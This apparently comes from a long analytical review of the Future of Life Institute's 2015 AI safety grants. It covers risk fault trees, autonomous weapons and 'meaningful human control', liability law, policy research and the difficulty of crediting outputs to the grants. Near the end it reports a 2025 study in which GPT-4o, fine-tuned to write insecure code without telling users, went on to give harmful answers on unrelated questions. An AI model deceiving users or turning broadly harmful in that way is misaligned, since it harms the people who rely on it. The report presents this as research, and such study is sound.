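├── 2. It has harmful goals (either cause is enough)
│      ├── Designers choose the wrong goals: 0.2
│      └── Its goals change as it learns: 0.1
└── 3. People fail to contain it: 0.5
```

The chance that neither cause of harmful goals occurs is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the second branch has a probability of 0.28. The probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7%.

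This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. But a hurried company might both choose bad goals and neglect containment. If containment failed 90% of the time when the goals were harmful, the answer would be 12.6%.

Without an accident record, the inputs are guesses. Halving all four would change the tree's result to 0.9%, and doubling them would change it to 52%, so a precise-looking answer may give readers false confidence.

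In the project summary that the Future of Life Institute reprints, Baum's team accepted that "deep uncertainty" was inevitable but argued that existing information and methods could still produce significant progress. In 2017 Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy examined this uncertainty by using a dispute between the AI researchers Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel to vary the inputs to their risk estimate, such as the chance that people could tell what an AI valued. The estimate changed a great deal, which they considered useful because it showed which disagreements matter most to a decision.

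Some conclusions don't depend on most of the guesses. In the tree above, making sure that designers choose the right goals would reduce the risk from 7% to 2.5%, while preventing later changes would reduce it only to 5%. Choosing the right goals is the better remedy whatever probabilities go in branches 1 and 3, as long as neither is zero. But somebody still has to judge whether designers' mistakes are more likely than later changes, and the tree won't show any cause that its authors left out.

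Interest in fault trees has grown as governments and companies try to set limits on acceptable risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) includes them among the tools of risk analysis, and argues that existing studies of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use for setting such limits or choosing between safeguards.

### When to work on safety, and how fast machines could improve

Cotton-Barratt, at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, planned to model which kinds of safety research to fund first. The answer depends on when human-level AI will arrive and on how quickly extra work on a problem becomes less useful.

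Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives soon, after only 10 people have worked on safety, and a 90% chance that it arrives later, after 1,000 have. If one more researcher is worth 1/n when n others have worked on the problem, the expected value of adding one is 0.1/10 = 0.01 for early arrival and 0.9/1,000 = 0.0009 for late arrival. An extra researcher is therefore worth about 11 times as much preparing for early arrival, even though it is less likely. The conclusion reverses if early arrival would leave too little time for any research to help, or if research now trains many of the people who will work on the problem later.

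Cotton-Barratt had published the basic argument in early 2015, before FLI chose the grants. The project was meant to add estimates of the important quantities, including how much better people are at solving problems close at hand than distant ones. According to FLI's page, by June 2016 Cotton-Barratt had developed informal models and wanted to separate cases in which one group with AI gains a decisive advantage from cases in which none does. The page lists no finished model. In the proposal, future systems were also expected to have different architectures from those of 2015. That was partly right, since today's language models use a design from 2017. But they are still neural networks, so some research on 2015 systems was more useful than the proposal implied.

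Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked how quickly AI could go from human level to far beyond it. The proposal relied on complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If solving a problem with n parts takes n² steps, a computer a million times faster can solve a problem with 1,000 times as many parts in the same time. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster computer can handle only about 20 more parts. A machine that improved its own hardware would therefore advance quickly on some tasks and barely at all on others.

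FLI lists no paper on this by Selman, and complexity theory alone can't settle the question. The limits it proves usually apply to solving every case exactly, but many practical cases are much easier, as Selman's earlier research on logic puzzles helped show. People also face these limits. As the board grows, perfect play at Go becomes far too hard for any computer, but the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016 because it only had to play better than a person.

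## Weapons, liability and AI policy: a dataset and documentary analysis

Heather Roff's project, which received a grant of $136,918, studied weapons that armies already had. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, delegates kept citing the same two or three examples, such as Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives into radars. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for better data. Roff responded with a database of 284 weapon systems, according to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Heather Roff*.

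The database covers weapons from the largest manufacturers in the top five arms-exporting countries: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. Most of the weapons were in service, and Roff marked those still in development. Each weapon is coded for about 20 variables, most of them capabilities that it either has or lacks. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017), a presentation on the project, explains how Roff combined the codes into three weighted scores, each with a maximum of 1. Self-mobility covers moving without help, self-direction covers finding and identifying targets, and self-determination covers deciding to attack, sharing information with other machines, setting or changing goals, and learning.

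### Coding a missile

Brimstone, a European antitank missile, was one of the systems studied, according to *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) by Article 36, a British disarmament group that worked with Roff. In one mode, the aircrew gives Brimstone an area to search. The missile flies there, looks for radar echoes that match an armoured vehicle and attacks a matching target. If it finds none, it destroys itself. The coding below applies Roff's variables to that description as an illustration, so Roff's own entry may differ.

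| Score | Capability | Brimstone |
|---|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Moves by itself | 1 |
| | Navigates | 1 |
| | Homes in on a target | 1 |
| | Stays in an area for a long time | 0 |
| Self-direction | Identifies targets | 1 |
| | Tells one kind of object from another | 1 |
| | Ranks targets | 0 |
| | Acquires a target | 1 |
| Self-determination | Decides to attack | 0 or 1 |
| | Shares information automatically | 0 |
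| | Sets goals or plans | 0 |
| | Changes its own goals | 0 |
| | Learns | 0 |

With equal weights, Brimstone scores 0.75 for self-mobility and either 0 or 0.2 for self-determination. The second score depends on an important entry, whether the weapon decides to attack. The crew chose the area and the type of target, but the missile's guidance system selected the vehicle to hit. Governments have argued for years about how to judge such cases, but the coder must record the answer as a single digit.

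Brimstone fits Roff's main finding that most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had much self-determination. Roff expected that to change, because armed forces wanted weapons that could identify targets better, communicate, learn and carry out vaguer instructions. Roff told Conn (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons*, that many of the weapons had been in service for decades while their makers upgraded one component after another. A rule that applied only to new robots would therefore not cover older missiles with updated software.

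### What a list of capabilities leaves out

Public data shows what manufacturers say a weapon can do, which may not be how soldiers use it. Bode et al. (2023) discuss the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. In 2021 a UN report described such weapons hunting down retreating fighters in Libya, and many journalists called this the first use of an autonomous weapon in battle. The manufacturer's head replied that the drone can't select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. Outsiders can't easily check which account is right, so a coder could defend either a 0 or a 1. Roff's sample also excluded manufacturers in Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, and Israel, where the Harpy is made.

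Yes-or-no codes also hide differences of degree. Phalanx, a gun that protects ships, can fire at incoming missiles without human approval. It would get the same 1 for deciding to attack as a drone that searched a city for people. The code doesn't record what the weapon may attack, where or for how long, which are the first things a lawyer would ask about. The scores are more useful for showing trends and relative differences, as Roff and Moyes intended, than for judging any one weapon.

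The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's larger survey, *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), covered 381 systems. It sorts weapons by type as well as by function, so it separates air defences such as Phalanx from drones that circle while they search for a target. In 2021 Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied how people work with automated air defences. They concluded that decades of automation had left many operators approving decisions they had little chance to assess. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft that the system had misidentified, killing three people. A database of capabilities can't reveal that kind of failure, because it arises from how the crew and the machine work together.

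### Meaningful human control, element by element

Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It caught on quickly at the UN talks, partly because nobody had said exactly what it required. Roff and Moyes (2016) tried to make it more specific in *Meaningful human control, artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats. Their first premise was that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. Their second was that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control.

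Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy an enemy radar. The drone should be predictable, so she knows it will attack this radar and not the one at a civilian airport. It should be reliable, and if a part breaks it should fail safely, perhaps by ditching in an empty field. It should be transparent, meaning its operators can find out what goals it is following and why it did what it did.

Besides a well-engineered drone, the commander needs accurate information about the result she wants, how the drone works and the place where it will operate. If nobody tells her that ambulances are parked beside the radar, even a perfectly predictable drone will do something she didn't intend.

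She has to act while her information is still true, and there must be some way to intervene in time. Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they allow another machine to do the intervening. The last element is accountability. Some person must answer for the outcome and know this beforehand, and the organisations that produced the weapon must answer for their part.

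These elements apply before, during and after fighting. Before a war, control depends on design, purchasing and training, and afterwards on investigations and courts. The strictest requirement applies during the fighting, when a person must make a legal judgement about each attack. Roff and Moyes derive this requirement from the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to protect civilians. A weapon therefore must not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

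The effect of requiring human control then depends on what counts as one attack. A drone that searches within 2 km of a point for half an hour covers about 13 km². If it searches within 50 km for three days, it covers 625 times the area for 144 times as long, so its commander can't know who will be there when it strikes. If armies could call the whole search a single attack, one order would cover all of it. Roff and Moyes want the requirement to prevent such a broad definition, but they set no limit in kilometres or hours. They acknowledge that an attack can involve several uses of force against several targets, and they leave the boundary to political negotiation.

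They also leave room for very different ideas of control. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Roff insists that the phrase refers to rules and processes, and has never required a person to pull every trigger. Nobody has physical control of an arrow or a bomb after release, and an unguided mortar fired by a person may kill more civilians than a more accurate automated weapon. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who also had a 2015 grant, told Conn that control means a person can call the weapon off if necessary. A weapon that nobody can recall after launch might therefore meet Roff's definition, if the rules around it were good enough, but not Asaro's.

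### "Control" or "judgment"?

Since 2012 a Defense Department directive has required that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the wording the United States prefers. American officials have argued that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. A sailor, for example, can't approve each shot at a missile that will arrive in seconds. Officials also distinguish controlling a machine from making judgements about the use of force. A pilot who steers a bomb by hand may not know who is underneath, while an automated weapon may carry out the commander's intention more accurately.

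Critics object that "appropriate" sets no minimum, since the army that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate. American officials can reply that "meaningful" is no more precise. Roff and Moyes largely accept this, and say that the word is only a placeholder for details that governments still have to agree on.

In a second UN paper, in December 2016, Roff argued that the two phrases amount to the same thing. The US military's law manual says that the duties to spare civilians and avoid excessive harm bind people, not weapons. A person must therefore be able to carry out those duties, which is what supporters of meaningful human control want. According to Article 36, the paper concluded that this requirement would seriously limit autonomous weapons, and that weapons that learn would be unacceptable because commanders couldn't know what they would do.

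Roff's argument works as a reading of American law but was less accurate as a prediction of American diplomacy. If the US government had read its own phrase as Roff did, it would have had little reason to oppose the elements on Roff and Moyes's list when they appeared in a draft UN text ten years later.

### What the grant added

The phrase "meaningful human control" predates the grant. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held a meeting on it in May 2014 (*Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, published a working paper on it in March 2015 (CNAS 2015), four months before FLI announced the awards. In *Filling the Empty Box*, the legal scholars Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36's reports with making the idea central to the debate. Roff and Moyes had also been working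 together since 2014.

FLI's money paid for expert meetings, the database and the list of elements. Roff and Moyes state in their April 2016 paper that they wrote it under the grant. Moyes brought a shorter version, *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), to the same UN meeting, and it draws on his work with Roff. The two also spoke separately at a Red Cross meeting that March and at the UN meeting in April, and they appeared at an event Canada hosted in December. Roff's December paper is less clearly a grant output. Article 36 says it builds on the FLI project, but Roff credits Canada's defence department with supporting the work.

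SIPRI (2020) and the Red Cross later worked together on what control requires in practice. They made the elements more concrete by recommending limits on a weapon's targets, on the time and place of its use, and on how people supervise it. Unlike the 2016 paper, their recommendations include limits that negotiators can express as numbers.

In a post written after a 2024 conference in Vienna, Roff is disappointed that ten years of debate have produced little clarity, although the phrase has a strong following. It did rather better at bringing governments to the negotiating table, which was its purpose according to Moyes, who Roff says privately called it a "political concept".

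### The UN talks of 2025 and 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In December 2016 they set up a formal group of government experts on autonomous weapons. By 2025 the group's draft text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the American term "judgement" with Article 36's "control". That May, governments also discussed the subject at UN headquarters in New York, where a majority can adopt a resolution. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was ready to serve as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

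The group finished its work in September 2026. American and Russian diplomats weakened the text with heavy revisions in the last 15 hours, according to Yu (2026), *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. They removed requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review targets picked by an AI system before a strike, according to a Chinese news agency's summary of the same investigation, Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. Each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes. The Post relied on three unnamed people and on documents it had seen.

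Predictability and reliability are the first two items on Roff and Moyes's list, though the drafters may not have taken them from the 2016 paper, because engineers and other governments used the same words. The dispute was still about substance, since a government that objected only to the word "meaningful" would have had no need to delete "reliable".

Tan also reports that the Pentagon's directive, as revised in 2023, contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days, and the government had not published a new version by late September.

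Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the surviving text was still a sufficient basis for a treaty. The decision fell to a conference of all the member states in Geneva that November. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

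In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By about 2 a.m. on November 21, it had become a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still refused. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

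The experts therefore have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while Max Tegmark of FLI called it "an empty agreement". The ambassador has a point, since the earlier group had no mandate to produce an instrument for adoption, but the countries that blocked a treaty this time can do so again in 2028.

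Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. Defenders of this route say such treaties can make a weapon disreputable even among countries that never sign. That may be harder with autonomous weapons than with landmines, which are easy to recognise, because a Brimstone missile looks the same whether the missile or the pilot selects the target.

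After the conference, the Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Eleven years after the grant, the phrase is in common use, and governments disagree about the elements that Roff and Moyes included in it.

### When nobody meant to cause harm

Peter Asaro, at The New School in New York, received about $117,000 to study who should be liable for what autonomous machines do, in peace as well as war. A 2016 conference paper, "The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents", explains why this is hard to decide. The law usually holds people liable for harm they intended or should have foreseen, but an autonomous machine may do things that neither its maker nor its owner could predict. The machine can't be held liable either, because it isn't a legal person, has no money to pay damages and has no reason to fear punishment.

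Suppose a delivery robot injures someone once in 100,000 trips, in a way nobody could have foreseen, and each injury costs $50,000. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim has to show that somebody was careless, and since nobody was, the victim bears the whole cost. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays whether or not it was careless. This costs the manufacturer an average of 50 cents a trip, which it can add to the price or insure against, and gives it a reason to make the robot safer.

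If courts apply strict liability to every surprising outcome, companies may hold back useful machines, and small companies may be unable to get insurance. Strict liability works best when it is clear whose machine caused the harm. If one company trained a model, another adapted it and a customer connected it to a bank account, the victim may not know whom to sue.

Another proposal was to make machines legal persons, as companies are. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this for the most advanced robots, and the next year more than 150 experts signed a letter against it. A robot with legal personality but no assets would shield its manufacturer from liability without compensating the people it harmed. Compulsory insurance could provide the money, but it could do so without making the robot a legal person.

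Lawmakers have mostly chosen to hold companies responsible. A 2024 European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so its maker is liable for harm caused by defects even if the maker wasn't negligent. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove a defect, a court may presume one. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put these rules into national law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on harm caused by somebody's fault in using AI. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for how each approved self-driving car drives. The United States largely leaves the question to state law and the courts. In August 2025, for example, a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software.

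These laws narrow the gap Asaro described but don't close it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and nobody has settled how safe that is for a general-purpose model that gives a different answer each time. Asaro's project was also meant to lead to a book, but it isn't clear whether one has appeared.

The gap is much wider in war. Asaro points out in the interview with Conn that the victims of a bomb can't sue the company that made it, so weapons manufacturers lack the financial pressure that leads carmakers to improve their cars. Criminal law usually requires intention, so if a weapon attacks a market and nobody intended it to, there may be no war criminal to convict. Asaro worries most that commanders could exploit this by committing atrocities and blaming the robots. Weapons have already hit the wrong target by mistake. In a US test in the 1980s,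 a Harpoon missile homed in on a passing merchant ship, with fatal results.

Roff and Moyes think existing law can do more if courts treat the weapon as a tool. Commanders are already responsible for crimes by subordinates under their "effective control" if they fail to prevent or punish those crimes. Roff has also compared advanced weapons to the dolphins and sea lions that navies train to find mines. An animal's handler can be guilty of neglecting a duty to train it properly, though the animal isn't put on trial. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that recklessness, without intention, can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who launched a weapon knowing that it often mistook buses for trucks might be guilty on that basis, but one who had good reason to trust it would not.

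### The Oxford and Cambridge policy centre

The program's largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its Oxford base was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The centre was to study what governments and companies should do as AI came to exceed human abilities in most areas.

Its best-known paper is Bostrom's "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", which appeared in 2017, soon after OpenAI launched with a promise to share its research. Bostrom asked what would happen if developers published more of their code, methods and data. He expected the effects to be mostly good in the short and medium term, because more people could use and improve the technology. He found the long-term effects harder to assess, because openness also helps competitors catch up.

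For example, suppose the leading developer is two years ahead of its rivals when it keeps its methods secret, and needs one year to make a very powerful system safe. It can stop for that year and still be first. If everyone publishes everything, its lead may shrink to three months, and it would lose the race if it stopped for a year. A developer that expects this may skip the safety work.

But secrecy makes it more likely that one small group will control the technology and use it for its own ends. Openness also lets outsiders find flaws and work on safety with the most advanced systems. Bostrom concluded that openness about safety methods and an organisation's goals looked good even in the long term, but that openness about capabilities might not.

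The argument depends on the leader using its lead for safety. If the leader would race ahead anyway, a longer lead doesn't improve safety, and secrecy only makes it harder for others to notice the racing. Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness has held up better than any general verdict on openness. Developers now argue mainly about releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run and modify it. A company can keep those private while publishing its safety research. In 2023, OpenAI stopped describing how it built its main models, citing both competition and safety. That is consistent with Bostrom's analysis but isn't evidence that the company relied on it.

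Research on AI policy at the institute grew into a separate group under the political scientist Allan Dafoe. According to the group's review of 2018, it had five full-time researchers by the end of that year and called itself the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Its work in 2018 included a research agenda for the field, a widely reported study of how criminals and governments could misuse AI, and a paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn on what good policy for superintelligent machines would have to achieve.

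It is hard to say how much of this came from the 2015 grant. The new group worked in the same institute and on the same subject as the 2015 project, and Bostrom took part in both. But GovAI's review mentions a separate $276,000 award from FLI and £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy had given the institute as a whole. The 2015 grant probably helped start AI policy research at Oxford, while larger grants from other funders paid for most of its growth.

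GovAI, the main successor to the policy work, left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped GovAI's host, the Future of Humanity Institute, from hiring or raising money in 2020. The institute closed on April 16, 2024, after the faculty decided not to renew its remaining staff's contracts, but GovAI continued to publish and train researchers.

### A code of ethics for AI research

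Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, led a $125,000 project with the philosopher Paula Boddington on a code of ethics for AI researchers. Boddington's 2017 book, *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, is mainly about how to write such a code and what could go wrong. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, and no single principle appeared in all of them. Such codes may not change behaviour. In a 2018 study by Andrew McNamara and colleagues, software developers and students who had seen the code of the main American computing society made much the same choices in ethical dilemmas as those who hadn't. AI researchers, unlike doctors, don't need a licence that they could lose for breaking a code. However, companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show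 that they are obeying the AI Act, which is enforced with fines.

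## Workshops, training and the question of what the grants caused

In its call for proposals, FLI expected about 15% of the money to go to education, but the four grants for training and workshops were worth $449,000, about 7% of the total. Several research teams also ran events. According to FLI's *2016 Making a Difference Annual Report*, the grants had funded 15 workshops by the end of 2016.

The workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" took place in New York on June 23, 2016, during ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The organisers included four leaders of 2015 grants (Percy Liang, Thomas Dietterich, Adrian Weller and Jacob Steinhardt) and two MIRI researchers. In their call for papers, they asked how a system should act when new data looks nothing like its training data, and how people can monitor a large system well enough to step in. Participants discussed attacks on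 data, agents that account for risk, and "red teams" that try to corrupt a system before an enemy does.

The workshop continued after its first grant year. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk co-sponsored a second edition at the NIPS conference later in 2016, with 29 papers (CSER, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*). A third followed at ICML in 2017 (ICML, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*). Repeat editions are better evidence of interest than high attendance, because they require people to keep submitting work. But some of those 29 papers would surely have gone to another workshop if this one hadn't existed.

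### Who came, and what that proves

MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day series of talks and weekend workshops in Berkeley in May and June 2016. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports 17 talks, over 50 participants from 25 institutions and an average of 15 people present each day. At that rate, the average participant came for less than a week of the 22 days. The Future of Humanity Institute's account describes 15 people "presenting" each day, which is impossible with 17 talks in all.

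Lists of names are more useful than totals, but they can still mislead. Owain Evans, Jan Leike, David Abel and David Krueger all attended the weekend workshop in Berkeley on how to specify preferences. The same year, Evans published one paper with Abel and another with Krueger and Leike. The workshop may not have led to these papers. Evans lists Abel and Krueger among the researchers he mentored in 2016, and Leike worked at the same institute as Evans, so they may have attended together because they were already collaborating.

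The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 87 workshops that grantees "organized and/or participated in", which is its largest figure and the least informative. Its list of such events includes a lecture by Stuart Russell at the physics laboratory CERN. It also includes three talks given before FLI announced the grants, one by Michael Wellman on June 4, 2015 and two by Francesca Rossi that April and June.

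Wendell Wallach's $180,000 project at The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State, aimed to connect researchers who were working on the same problem in different fields. Twenty-five people came to the first meeting, in April 2016, including representatives of the US Office of Naval Research and the World Economic Forum. For the second meeting, that autumn, the organisers also invited scientists who had never considered the problem.

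The project's final report is Wallach, Gomes and colleagues' *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*. The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* announced two public events for December 4, 2018, one in New York and one at Yale, to present the recommendations. The Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) pictures five people at the New York event, four of whom had led 2015 grants.

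In a summary quoted by The Hastings Center, the organisers credit their own workshops with "a seminal role" in creating a worldwide network on AI safety and ethics. Some of that network must have existed before the workshops, since the first meeting drew on institutions that had already taken up the subject.

Less is known about the other training grants. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches people to reason better, planned a 2016 workshop for 45 promising AI students. If its whole $112,000 grant was for the workshop, that came to about $2,500 a student. Steinhardt's $88,000 grant was for SPARC, a summer school for exceptionally gifted high-school students, with two classes on AI's effects on society. When FLI wrote its 2016 report, Moshe Vardi was still organising a one-day summit in Washington on AI and jobs, planned for spring 2017. FLI's list of results has no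 entry for any of the three.

Even a full record of the students' later careers wouldn't be enough to measure the summer school's effect, because a teenager who competes in the International Mathematical Olympiad has a good chance of becoming a researcher without it. Somebody would also have to follow similar students who didn't attend.

### How many papers?

In its 2016 report, FLI claims 43 "published, peer-reviewed papers", but the bibliography lists only 42. The web page lists 43 because it includes the Reykjavik report from 2013. Seven of the other 42 entries name no journal or conference, including the logical induction paper, which FLI labels a working paper. At least two of the seven later appeared in a journal or at a conference.

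At least four of the papers appeared at the AAAI conference in February 2016. The submission deadline was in mid-September 2015, about two weeks after FLI's projects were due to begin on September 1. The researchers must have done most of the work for these papers before the money arrived, even if the grants helped them finish or present it.

Counting each paper as one also hides shared funding, as with the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

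But the count is also too low, because most of the payments in 2016 were first instalments and much of the work described in earlier sections, including influence functions and Certigrad, came later. When *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) announced FLI's second round of grants, FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna still put the first round's total at "over 40 papers".

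### A funder's review

The fullest assessment is Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), written a year and a half into the projects. It sorts many of them into groups:

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's judgement |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the program |
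| 6 | Policy and strategy work that it probably wouldn't have funded; some might well have happened anyway |
| 8 | Run by people or groups in the effective altruism community, who were somewhat likely to do similar work anyway |
| 2 | The Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, both likely to be valuable |

If no project belongs to two groups, Open Philanthropy gave no verdict on eight of the 37 projects. The group of nine is the only one for which it clearly said the work probably depended on the program, and it had low confidence in that judgement because it hadn't studied the projects in depth.

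Open Philanthropy also tried to estimate the effect of its own contribution. About eight of the winning projects had been below the funding line when it decided to contribute. It concluded from their first-year reports that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by giving other teams less. Open Philanthropy thought the additional effect on the number of papers and workshops was "probably relatively small".

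The reviewers had helped run the process they were judging. Daniel Dewey had helped FLI administer the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, and Howie Lempel had helped design about ten of the budgets. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, sat on the selection panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy takes this as a sign that Amodei's presence was useful. That reasoning is circular, because Amodei was on the panel and its approval of the proposals can't show that it chose well. Open Philanthropy also praises the ICML workshop organised by Steinhardt, another of its advisers. FLI's staff read the review before publication. Most projects aren't named in it, so outsiders can't check the verdicts.

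Still, the review includes criticism that a funder had no reason to invent, such as a concern about relabelled research in proposals that "nominally address" safety. FLI had barred such relabelling and warned applicants that a project suited to the usual government funders would generally not suit its program. The AAAI papers don't prove that anyone broke these rules, but they show why the rules are hard to enforce, since a team can finish an old paper in September and start on a new question in October.

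Open Philanthropy was also surprised that many three-year projects had budgets averaging only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. On that budget, a professor can more easily add a question to an existing research program than start a new program.

The reviewers also looked for effects on much larger US government programs. Russell had persuaded the National Science Foundation (NSF) to include language similar to FLI's in a call for proposals. But an NSF official had contacted him partly because of the open letter of January 2015, so the change may have resulted from the letter rather than the grants. Open Philanthropy also suspected that publicity about the grants was linked to an explainable AI program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific evidence.

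### A donor's view

In December 2016, a donor who had read more than 26 papers supported by the grants gave a more independent judgement in a comparison of AI-risk organisations on the Effective Altruism Forum. The donor had interned at MIRI and had friends at several of the organisations, but hadn't helped to choose the grants.

The donor doubted that giving to FLI was the best way to fund important research. Much of its money went to short-term projects, and people who wanted to support long-term ones could usually give directly to MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. But the donor saw no other way to support some research, such as a paper by Steinhardt and others on getting useful work from unreliable helpers. The review concluded that FLI's main achievement was to make concern about AI risk respectable, but that FLI's contribution to that change was hard to measure.

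All five papers that the donor rated most valuable that year had some link to the grants. Three were MIRI's papers on logical induction, cooperation between programs and the grain of truth. But MIRI spent about $1.75 million in 2016, and FLI's $250,000, spread over three years, would have covered about 5% of spending at that rate. MIRI would very probably have pursued the same questions without the grant, since few other people were working on them and they were the reason MIRI existed.

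### Crediting the grants with later work

The most common mistake in judging a program like this is to credit it with everything its grantees went on to do. Several became prominent, so the list of their work is impressive, but others paid for much of it. Three well-known papers show how much a funding note can change what is credited to the program.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, such as harmful side effects and unfamiliar data, and suggests experiments that ordinary researchers could try. It acknowledges Paul Christiano's FLI grant, so it is a grant output, although FLI's list omits it. But Christiano was one of six authors, and he did a minority of his work on it as a contractor for another organisation and at OpenAI. The paper also acknowledges Google Brain, and parts of it grew out of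 informal essays that two of the authors had already written. FLI's $50,000 grant to Christiano helped, but the paper would probably have appeared in some form without it.

In the second case, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips and asked which was better. A program learned a reward function from the answers and trained an agent to maximise it. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of training, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. This was an important step towards using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on language models.

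"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" isn't an output of the 2015 grants, although Christiano had one on human oversight, Evans read a draft, and the paper cites Russell's group. The acknowledgements thank OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting the work and don't mention FLI. By the researchers' estimate, 5,000 human comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The main expense was the researchers' time, which the two companies provided. Christiano's grant may have helped him think about oversight, but that is a guess.

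The third case came ten years after the 2015 grants. In 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling users it was insecure. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They called this emergent misalignment. According to the published article's funding note, Open Philanthropy supported Betley and Evans, and OpenAI provided computing credits. Evans had also won $225,000 in FLI's separate 2018 round. The 2015 project was about inferring people's preferences from their mistakes, and the 2025 experiment does not depend on its results.

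The grants may still have helped people start careers in AI safety. William Saunders and Girish Sastry worked with Evans in 2017 on the experiments with a human overseer, which FLI helped to fund. Both later worked at OpenAI, and Evans lists Saunders as an alignment researcher at Anthropic. But people who choose to work on AI safety before it is fashionable are likely to stay in the field with or without a grant.

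Comparing applicants FLI narrowly funded with those it narrowly rejected could help show what the grants caused. FLI's panel was supposed to rank the finalists, so projects just above and just below the funding cutoff should have been similar in quality. If the two groups' later work differed greatly, the money would be a plausible cause. With only about eight projects on each side, a small effect would be impossible to detect, and no one appears to have published such a comparison.
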